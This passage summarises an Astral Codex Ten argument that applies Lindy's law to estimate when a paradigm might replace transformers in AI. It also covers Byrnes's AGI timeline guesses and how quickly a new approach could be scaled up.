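Astral Codex Ten argues that even someone who agrees with Byrnes or LeCun shouldn't assume the next paradigm is far away. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for how long something will last when its age is the only clue. If a paradigm has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives a 50% chance of an equally important replacement within nine years and a 25% chance within three. It gives a 25% chance of a change as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, within a little over five years.

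These numbers depend on which events count as new paradigms. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 would give a 50% chance of another new paradigm within two years. The rule also ignores what is known about the field, such as how many people are looking for a replacement and how hard it might be to find. Byrnes, who has thought about the problem in much more detail, guessed that artificial general intelligence would take 5 to 25 years and added "but who knows really".

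Alexander also thinks companies could scale up a new kind of system quickly, because they already have the computing power. ChatGPT came about five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up. Byrnes expects an even shorter gap, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive result and an AI that surpasses people at almost everything. If he is right, progress on today's benchmarks is very weak evidence about when AI will take over AI research, and language models could keep improving steadily until a different approach suddenly overtakes them.
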